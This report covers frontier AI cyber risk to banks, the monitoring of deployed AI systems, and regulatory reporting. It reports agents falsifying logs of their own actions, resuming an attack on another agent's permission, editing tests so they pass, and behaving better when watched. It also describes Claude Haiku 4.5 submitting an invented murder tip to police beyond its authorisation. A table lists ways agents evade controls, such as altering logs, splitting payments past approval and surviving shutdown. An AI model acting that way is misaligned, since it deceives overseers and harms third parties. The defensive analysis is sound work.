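Firms have long relied on attackers being slow. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, and often waits up to 90 days before publishing so the maker can prepare a patch. After publication, attackers need time to write an exploit and adapt it to a target, and firms use that time to test and install the patch.

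The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) explains how AI removes much of the delay between the release of a patch and attacks on the flaw it fixes. An attacker can locate the flaw by comparing the code before and after the patch. A model can then write an exploit that works on any system without the patch. The board reports that current models can do all this in well under a day. If a bank needs three days to test a patch for its payment system, then for at least two of those days it must either run a system that attackers know how to enter or rely on a patch it hasn't finished testing.

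An untested patch can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion.

A flaw in a shared supplier's software can cause failures at many of its customers at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund argue that this risk matters more than any new kind of attack. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given month. If their systems have nothing in common, the chance of all ten having a breach in the same month is practically zero. If the whole risk comes from one program that all ten use, the chance is 1%.

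Attacks are also becoming cheap. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, put the computing cost of a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with several other leading models, and as little as $50 with the cheapest. These are prices per attempt, so a cheaper model saves an attacker nothing if it never succeeds. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, so a success there would have cost roughly $8,000 to $17,000 on average.

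### More flaws than firms can fix

Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, researchers and companies reported about 7 critical flaws a day worldwide from 2018 to 2021, 10 a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

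Neither figure measures how much better the models had become, because Anthropic was paying for much of the searching, and the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have both grown. But a bank's maintenance staff have to deal with the flaws whether better models or more spending led to their discovery.

Suppose a firm used to receive reports of 100 serious flaws a month and had just enough staff to fix them. If reports rise by 262%, to 362 a month, and the firm still fixes 100, its backlog grows by 262 each month.

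| Flaws the firm can fix in a month | Backlog after 3 months | Backlog after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 786 | 3,144 |
| 200 | 486 | 1,944 |
| 300 | 186 | 744 |
| 362 | 0 | 0 |

Even a short surge would have lasting effects. If reports returned to 100 a month after three months, a firm that could still fix only 100 would never clear its 786 old flaws. If it increased its capacity to 150 a month, it would need almost 16 months to clear them.

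A real firm would probably do better than this, because it doesn't use all the affected software, can fix dozens of flaws with one patch, and can start with the most dangerous flaws. However, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks tested Mythos Preview and found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The flaws a firm leaves until last may therefore be more dangerous than their ratings suggest.

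Firms were already falling behind on fixing software flaws before Mythos Preview. Crisanto and colleagues cite the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government agency's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Software flaws had also overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches compared with 13% for stolen passwords.

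The evidence of harm from the new flaws is much weaker. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that nobody had yet seen attackers exploit them widely. Attackers do use AI, but they don't need the newest models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person used Claude Code and the much older GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take data on up to 195 million people. Ordinary precautions, such as patching and changing passwords, could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved. In October, CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used Claude Code and a Chinese-made agent to hack South Korean banks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

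### What defenders have gained

Some of the rise in reported flaws is good news, because software makers can't fix flaws they don't know about. Monthly security fixes to Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Cloudflare used the model to find about 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them high-severity or critical. Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. These companies are Anthropic's partners, but the Firefox fixes are on the public record.

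AI also helps defenders respond to attacks. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours, a job it said would otherwise have taken days.

Defenders gain less where the work involves more than reading code. A model can find a flaw overnight, but the bank still has to test the patch, agree a time to switch off the system and coordinate with suppliers. It also has to protect every system, because an attacker needs only one way in. The ESRB expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, but expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. The shorter-term forecast seems right for banks with many old systems, but less certain for a company like Mozilla that writes its own software and can update it within days.

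### Power stations and water treatment plants

An attack on operational technology can cause physical damage. AISI's Cooling Tower test simulates such an attack on a power plant. The model has to get from the office network into the industrial one and send commands that disrupt the cooling system. This takes seven long steps, and an expert would need about 15 hours. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer restrictions on security work, never completed it.

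Mythos Preview's success does not show that it could shut down a well-run power station, because nobody defends the simulated plant.

The evidence on water systems consists mostly of warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Many of the companies that signed would profit if customers spent more on AI or security, though some also know what unreleased models can do.

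Plants of this kind are hard to patch. Many use old equipment whose designers never expected anyone to reach it through a network, and an operator may have to stop a pump to update its controller. The conventional safeguards that protect a machine from its own AI controller also help against attackers. An attacker who takes over a pump through the network cannot override a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure. But the valve will not help if the attacker turns the pump off and leaves a town without water.

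The US government has set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate how companies find, confirm and patch flaws across critical infrastructure. The executive order that set it up also gives eligible operators more access to government security tools. The order does not require AI companies to get a licence before they release a model.

### Restricted access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. The first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and in June Anthropic extended the programme to more than 15 countries. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone but relaxed its restrictions on security work only for users whose identity it had checked. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it judged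 that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at first limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

How much the programme helps firms outside it depends on who is in it. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the patch benefits, but a bank that uses the model to check its own private code does nothing for its competitors. The head start is also short, because open models catch up within months. In April, Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

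A government can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June, the US imposed export controls because of a possible way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, a public model. Anthropic cut off foreign users from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 1 July. A European bank that relied on either model for its defence would have lost it for almost three weeks because of a decision in which neither the bank nor its regulator had a say.

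### How supervisors responded in 2026

On 15 May, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They told financial firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, to fix more flaws more quickly, to prepare for flaws in suppliers' software, and to be able to recover quickly. According to a footnote, the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules. Regulators could cite the statement against a bank that took months to install a critical patch.

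The European Central Bank was firmer. In July, it gave banks until 31 October to fix their weaknesses, and the deadline also applied to the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

The ESRB, which published its report the same month, was the most pessimistic. It concluded that AI had caused a lasting increase in risk to the whole financial system, and that no fully effective framework existed for reducing that risk. Any solution would need AI companies, software makers, the volunteers who maintain open-source programs, banks and governments to act together.

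The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, asking governments to treat the safe release of AI models as a priority (FSB, 2026). He also told firms to prepare for several firms failing at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them.

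Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of 11 jurisdictions in September for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They found that authorities were mostly pressing firms to apply existing rules faster instead of writing new ones for AI. Germany's regulator, for example, created a team for short inspections of banks' technology, and Hong Kong's set up a task force to share information about threats. In the UK, a group of financial firms and authorities expects the time allowed for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours.

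### Whether faster use of existing rules is enough

The case for this approach is strong. A new law can take years to pass, and open models may catch up within months. Most attacks still use familiar methods, as in the Mexican case. Existing rules already require banks to patch their software, control access and plan for recovery. If organisations fix only a quarter of critical flaws, improving compliance is an obvious place to start.

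A bank cannot install a patch that its supplier has not written. Bank supervisors have much less power over the maker of an operating system than over a bank, and almost none over a volunteer who maintains a free program. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm which looks for flaws in shared software pays for the search while others get most of the benefit, so firms will search too little. Stricter supervision of each bank would not solve that. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

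Existing rules can also slow a bank down. Regulators require banks to test changes and assess their risks before installing them, and the ESRB acknowledges that this may delay a defence. Supervisors could specify, without a new law, which tests a bank may skip in an emergency. Telling a bank to follow the same procedures in hours instead of weeks leaves that unclear.

The argument for limiting access to models concerns the companies that develop them. According to Martin, Bailey warned that many countries have no safeguards on how companies develop and release advanced AI, and he has called for more international coordination on testing models before release. Adrian and colleagues also object that oversight of the most advanced models is largely voluntary and left to their developers. But they do not think limiting access would be enough. It delays attackers only until other models catch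 up, and as the export controls showed, it can also take tools away from defenders.

The supervisors' approach is therefore reasonable for what a bank controls, such as how quickly it patches its systems and whether it can rebuild them. It does much less about suppliers, and it leaves the timing of a dangerous release to the AI company. Anand and colleagues reported in October that sources expected more formal guidance in some jurisdictions.

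### A firm's own agents as insiders

A bank's own AI agent can also attack it. Like a dishonest employee, the agent already has an account, valid passwords and permission to change records, so patching offers little protection. It can do so without bad intentions, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An outsider might take control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

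Crisanto and colleagues list several controls for agents. Each has a weakness that a bank should plan for.

| Control | What it is for | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Staff know which agents exist and what each can reach | Employees set up agents without telling anyone |
| Activity log | Investigators can reconstruct what an agent did | The agent alters the log |
| Limited permissions | An agent that answers customers cannot make payments | The agent finds a password or gets help from another agent |
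| Human approval | A person checks each high-impact action first | The person approves without reading, or the agent splits one large payment into many small ones |
| A way to stop the agent | Staff can cut off its access at once | Copies keep running elsewhere, or records are left half changed |

Some of these failures have already happened in tests. Some OpenAI agents falsified records of their own actions, so a bank should keep its logs where agents cannot edit them. One agent resumed an attack after another posted permission, so an approval should count only if it comes from an identified person through a channel agents cannot use.

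Human approval also becomes impractical if a bank requires it too often. If an agent makes 2,000 payments a day and each takes one minute to check, the checking would take more than 33 hours. The bank would have to reserve approval for large or unusual payments and limit the daily total, so that splitting a large payment into smaller ones would not get around the check.

Limited permissions are the most dependable of these controls, but only if software outside the agent enforces them. Giving the agent an account that cannot access the payment system is much stronger protection than telling it in the prompt not to touch that system.

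According to Anand and colleagues, US regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The US guidance on model risk excludes agents, but Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that banks' AI systems operate safely. A bank would first have to know where its agents are, and the ESRB warns that this is difficult when AI is spread across customer services, internal processes and suppliers' products.

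### The weaknesses in cryptography

Unlike most flaws in programs, a flaw in the mathematics behind an encryption method may be impossible to patch, and every program that uses the method may have to switch to another.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, and the companies judged that they posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected methods. They also did not say whether they had trained the models for this kind of work, so it is unclear whether the ability was unplanned.

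A smaller sign of this had appeared in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature method, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

Officials had already caused some confusion. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Both can be true, since a threat may be serious without being immediate, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

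The companies and the government recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, which experts designed to withstand future quantum computers. The versions that the US standards agency has approved use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

Keeping the details secret makes it harder for attackers to repeat the discovery, but it also means a bank can't tell which of its systems to replace first. The bank can start by listing where it uses each cryptographic method and which data must stay secret longest. Replacing the encryption will not protect data that an attacker has already copied and can decrypt later. The bank should also make sure it can switch methods again, because a replacement may prove weak even if, like HAWK, it was designed to resist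 quantum computers.

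## How unanticipated behaviour can be detected in use

Restricting what an AI system can access limits the damage it can do, but someone still has to notice when the system starts to behave in a new way. Detecting such changes is one purpose of *post-market monitoring*, the collection and review of evidence on how a product behaves in use.

Unanticipated behaviour is hard to detect because a check must be designed to find something specific. A hospital can count how often an AI assistant gives the wrong dose of a drug, because a pharmacist knows the right dose, but it cannot count instances of a behaviour that nobody has thought of. For the same reason, the planned tests of the FDA's intensive care alarm could easily have missed its ability to predict instability.

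An operator can detect some unanticipated behaviour by defining what is normal and investigating anything else, or by having people review records of the system's actions without a checklist. Both methods take a lot of work. Most unusual behaviour is harmless, so the first produces many false alarms, and people can read only a small share of a busy system's records.

### Comparing a system with its own past

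The cheapest method is to compare a system's inputs and outputs with a *baseline*, a record of what they were like when the system was tested or first used. Engineers call a change from the baseline *drift*.

One common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models. The operator sorts the inputs or outputs into categories, then compares each category's share at the baseline, *b*, with its current share, *a*:

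PSI = the sum, over all categories, of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if no share has changed. Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to sort patients' messages by urgency:

| Category | Baseline share (*b*) | Share this month (*a*) | (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| Soon | 20% | 22% | 0.002 |
| Urgent | 10% | 18% | 0.047 |
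| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.064 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. A hospital that followed the rule would do nothing here, even though the share of messages the assistant marks as urgent has nearly doubled. If the assistant handles 1,000 messages a month, chance would rarely move that share by more than 2 percentage points, so a rise of 8 points is almost certainly real. The rule does not account for the number of messages, so the hospital should also look at each category separately.

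The index does not show what caused a change. The cause could be a flu outbreak, an update to the model by the supplier, or patients learning which words get a quick reply. The hospital can narrow this down by running last year's messages through the assistant again. If the assistant sorts them as it did before, the change is probably in the new messages rather than in the assistant.

The index also misses any change that doesn't alter the shares. If the assistant began adding diagnoses to its replies, it could still mark the same share of messages as urgent. Broader measurements, such as reply length, the number of tools used, and the time and tokens used per request, help detect such changes. An operator can see that the average request now uses three times as many tokens without knowing what the new behaviour is.

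Detecting unanticipated behaviour in use depends on having a baseline. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 to describe the problems practitioners face. Some workshop participants were still asking whether anyone had established a baseline, and others saw a need for agreed limits beyond which a deviation should trigger a review.

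Repeated testing gives an operator more control than watching everyday use. The hospital could keep 200 old messages with agreed answers. Every week, it could run each message through the assistant several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The results could reveal an update that the supplier had not announced. Adding tasks outside the assistant's purpose might also reveal an ability that nobody had planned.

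The tasks have to stay secret, because a model may otherwise learn the answers in training and score well without having the skill. This is hard when the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier receives every question. The hospital should therefore replace some of the tasks regularly. It also needs reliable answers to mark the model against, which Rao and colleagues found are often late, expensive or unavailable.

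### Reading what the system did

Logs of an agent's actions can show behaviour that is not visible in its final output. For example, if an agent makes a failing software test pass by editing the test instead of the software, the final output shows only that the test passed, but the log shows which file the agent changed.

Automatic log checks work best when they look for anything outside a list of permitted actions. An agent that answers customers' questions has no reason to open the payroll database, so any attempt deserves attention, and nobody has to predict why the agent might try. OpenAI's existing monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in if it had been running, which suggests that log checks can catch conduct nobody expected. But monitoring helps only if the operator switches it on and, as with banks' agents, keeps the log where the agent cannot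 edit it.

Incomplete logs are a common problem. According to Rao and colleagues, the parts of an AI system often run on separate computers, which makes it hard to assemble one record of what happened. Logs may also contain private information that the operator cannot legally share with the supplier. An employer has no log when staff use an AI service through a personal account.

Random human review is slower, but a person can notice something odd without having a rule for it. Reviewers should therefore be able to record anything strange, as well as fill in a form. But they can read only a limited number of cases. Suppose an assistant behaves in a harmful new way in 10 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the cases have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. If they read 10%, the chance is 65%. They may also miss the behaviour in a case they read, especially if they have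 come to trust the assistant.

Users see every case, and they can complain about things that no tester imagined. But participants in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy, and some users don't know that they can report a problem. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal an ability that users like, such as an alarm's tendency to sound early.

### Watching abilities instead of tasks

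Hospitals have usually monitored each AI tool separately, because each did one job. A model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is trained on a particular group of patients and gets worse as the hospital's patients change, so staff know roughly what to watch for. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this approach doesn't suit a general language model, because nobody trained it for a particular hospital task or population, and one hospital may use it for many tasks at once.

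*Capability-based monitoring* is a proposed method in which a hospital groups together all the tasks that rely on the same model and ability. The proposal lists eight groups: summarising, extracting information, classifying, answering clinical questions, simplifying, translating, finding documents, and checking the output of other models. For each group, the hospital tracks measures such as factual errors, how often staff edit the output, and differences between groups of patients. Automatic checks, often using a second language model, screen the output, and people review the flagged cases.

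Kellogg and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded appointments and write instructions for patients going home. Each type of document occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff look at the omissions from all three tasks together, they find that these happen when the input is too long, and that shortening it fixes all three.

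Combining the tasks makes it easier to distinguish a real increase from chance. Suppose each of the three tasks normally produces 10 incomplete summaries a month, and this month each produces 16. Chance alone would produce 16 or more on a given task in about one month in 20, so staff looking at only one task might reasonably ignore the increase. But the combined total has risen from 30 to 48, and chance would produce 48 or more in fewer than one month in 600.

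Combining the tasks can also hide a fault that affects only one of them. If one of three tasks produces 20 incomplete summaries instead of its usual 10, and the others still produce 10 each, the increase is obvious in the count for that task, but the total of 40 is much less unusual. A hospital would therefore need to check both the count for each task and the total.

There is little evidence that the method works in practice. Kellogg and colleagues report no trial and use a hypothetical hospital, so their proposal rests on the statistical argument and on what is known about how language models work.

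They also hope the method will catch emergent behaviours, but it is less suited to this because someone has to name an ability before the hospital can monitor it. They acknowledge that automatic measures will lag behind new abilities and that people will have to do more of the checking at first. They recommend making someone responsible for following what new models can do, and rewarding staff who report uses they have invented. These are sensible ways to find an unplanned capability, but they depend on staff being alert and willing to speak up. The monitoring itself is more likely to find an unexpected fault in an ability the hospital already knows about.

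### What a clean record can prove

Suppose reviewers have checked *n* cases and found no failures. If each case has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

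| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the clean record at this level of confidence. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be zero.

Utah can temporarily relax some of its rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began one such test, a one-year pilot of an app that prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. The app then issues prescriptions directly for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After this stage, doctors check a 10% sample of prescriptions each month, along with every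 case that involves a side effect or that the app passes to a doctor.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If doctors review 500 patients and find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser described the stages slightly differently, with about 500 patients reviewed after the first 100. That would bring the total to about 600 and the upper bound down to 0.5%.

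A lack of harm among the first 100 patients is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because the doctors can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. The number of prescriptions they reject is more informative, but a doctor may reject one only because they prefer another cream, so the 95% target does not measure safety.

A failure rate of 0.6% may be acceptable if the usual failure is irritated skin, but not if the app mistakes skin cancers for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments and cannot prescribe pills. This restriction protects patients from rare errors in the choice of drug better than 500 reviews could, but it does not help a patient whose cancer goes untreated.

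The 10% sample adds evidence slowly. Suppose the app issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 200 of them. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months of the pilot. If all 1,800 prescriptions checked in that time were sound, the bound for those months would be about 0.17%.

### Results from Utah's earlier pilot

Since January 2026, another company, Doctronic, has been testing an AI system in Utah that renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

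The 97% figure favours the AI, because a second doctor reviews a case only when the first disagrees with the AI. If a second doctor also reviewed some of the approved renewals, the results would show how often the first had missed a problem. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. In January, a state spokesperson said Doctronic's data showed the AI matching doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The two figures may measure agreement differently, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about a company's early figures.

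Axios also reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. Counting by group makes sense because a fault may affect only one kind of drug. If doctors instead reviewed 1,250 patients spread evenly over 191 drugs, they would see six or seven patients for each drug. Even if they found no failures, the failure rate for any one drug could still be more than a third.

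Accounts of the second phase differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors will review the next 1,000 patients after the fact, while Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. If doctors found no errors, reviewing all 1,000 patients would give a bound of 0.3%, while reviewing 100 of them would give a weaker bound of 3%.

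The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. A doctor or other licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, and Utah considered it too early for firm conclusions.

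### When most alarms are false

Automatic monitors can check every action, which avoids the problem of small samples, but their false alarms can far outnumber the bad actions they catch. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, and one in 10,000 is bad. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 bad actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Bad actions | Other actions |
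|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only about one alarm in 112 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work, to check them all. When so few alarms are real, staff are also likely to start dismissing them without reading them.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the remaining bad actions. Raising the share of bad actions caught from 90% to 99% would find nine more, while cutting the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would save staff about 9,000 checks. A second monitor could recheck the flagged actions, a task Kellogg and colleagues propose giving to people. This helps only if the second monitor does not make the same mistakes as the first, and two monitors built on the same language model may well do so.

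The example is also optimistic about unanticipated behaviour, because a company can measure a 90% detection rate only on kinds of bad action it already has examples of. The rate for new kinds may be much lower. For these, an alert when an agent tries to use something outside its permissions may be more useful than a model's judgement of whether an action looks suspicious.

### Choosing the size of each stage

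A regulator can use the 3/*n* rule to plan a staged release. It first decides what failure rate it would tolerate, based on how bad a failure would be. If the limit is one in 1,000, reviewers must check 3,000 cases without finding a failure before the company can claim to have met it. A limit of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 cases, which would take 2,500 hours of a doctor's time at five minutes per case.

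The rule also gives an upper bound on the risk of expansion. After *n* clean cases, a stage with *m* patients could produce up to about 3*m*/*n* failures. Going from 100 patients to 500 could therefore produce up to about 15 failures, and going from 500 to 5,000 could produce up to about 30. If even a few failures would be unacceptable, the next stage has to be small, or doctors have to keep approving prescriptions in advance.

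The company and regulator should also agree beforehand on what happens after a failure. One failure in 500 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%. Restarting the count is reasonable only after a real repair. With a true failure rate of 0.6%, a company has about a 5% chance of getting 500 cases without a failure. If it restarted ten times without fixing anything, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one such run.

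For the most serious harms, no practical number of reviewed cases is enough. A bank cannot wait for 3 million clean actions to learn whether its agent will attack the payment system less than once in a million. It has to keep the agent away from that system and test the agent in a simulation where an attack would do no damage.

### Where the 3/*n* rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the ones doctors reviewed. The first people to try a prescribing app may be younger and healthier than later users, so the app's clean record with them may not apply to a patient with several illnesses.

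The system may also change. If a supplier updates the model after 400 of 500 clean cases, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new version, and its bound is 3% instead of 0.6%. Doctronic could face this problem in Utah. Doctors considered 31% of its AI's refusals to renew a prescription overly cautious, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. The system would then renew prescriptions in cases it used to pass to a doctor, and its earlier record on renewals would include few cases like them.

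Failures may not be independent. Five hundred cases from one clinic may share the same computer settings and the same type of patient, so they provide less evidence than 500 cases from many clinics. One failure by an AI agent can also cause others, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Reviewers also miss failures. If doctors recognise only 80% of them, finding none in 500 cases provides about as much evidence as finding none in 400 cases with reviewers who miss nothing, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 0.75%. Finally, finding no failures is poor evidence about a model that can tell when people are testing or monitoring it and behaves better at those times.

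### What NIST and health regulators have published

The NIST report, published in March 2026, sorts monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system still works as intended, whether its computers provide a steady service, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. An unplanned capability doesn't clearly belong to any of these. The first kind includes measuring a system's capabilities, but NIST's question there is whether the system still works as intended, and a system can work as intended while also doing something new.

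Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and participants often did not know what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Suppliers have information about their models that operators cannot access, and both have commercial reasons not to share what they know. Monitoring is also expensive, particularly for agents that work on long tasks, and many organisations lack the staff to do it.

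The report records practitioners' repeated requests for guidance but does not provide it. Because the report relies on workshop notes and published papers, it is good evidence that these problems exist but cannot show how common each one is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been asking similar questions. On 30 September 2025, it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in everyday use, following a discussion by its advisory committee in November 2024. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) asked for practical methods already in use, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA was still asking how to monitor devices built on generative AI. Its question about relying more on monitoring and less on testing before approval is hard to answer because nobody has agreed on how to do the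 monitoring.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its own service and requires an effective plan for "both identified and potential risks". In addition to any other reports the law requires, Nolla sends the state monthly figures on patients served and outcomes observed. These figures could reveal a rise in side effects, but they would show a new kind of behaviour only if Nolla had already noticed it and counted it as an outcome.

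## What must be reported to regulators, and who can act on it

Suppose the intensive care alarm that began to sound early runs on a rented language model. A nurse who notices may tell the hospital's equipment manager, who may tell the device company, which may ask the model's supplier whether anything has changed. The news reaches FDA, which can order a recall, only if everyone earlier in this chain decides it is worth passing on.

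Under US medical device rules, unplanned AI capabilities can go unreported. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they need not report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The device manufacturer must report a malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence would probably kill or seriously injure someone. However, an alarm that sounds early and turns out to be right is not obviously a malfunction. The AI model's supplier usually has no duty to the FDA because it doesn't make a medical device.

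### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. It filled in and submitted the form, posing as someone who might have seen a person matching the description near the scene.

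The model had used an ordinary ability in a way that nobody authorised. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit sending a form. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, but the police could not have known that from the text.

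The department's software marked the tip as spam, and no officer read it. Anthropic found the tip and shut down the test on 28 September, then told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The warning came 81 days after the tip, because Anthropic took 72 days to discover it and another nine to tell the police.

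The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it told them as soon as it had finished its technical review. It had other cases to investigate, but that is a weak reason for waiting nine days. Anthropic could have warned them in one line that a murder file might contain an invented witness, even before it knew why the model wrote it.

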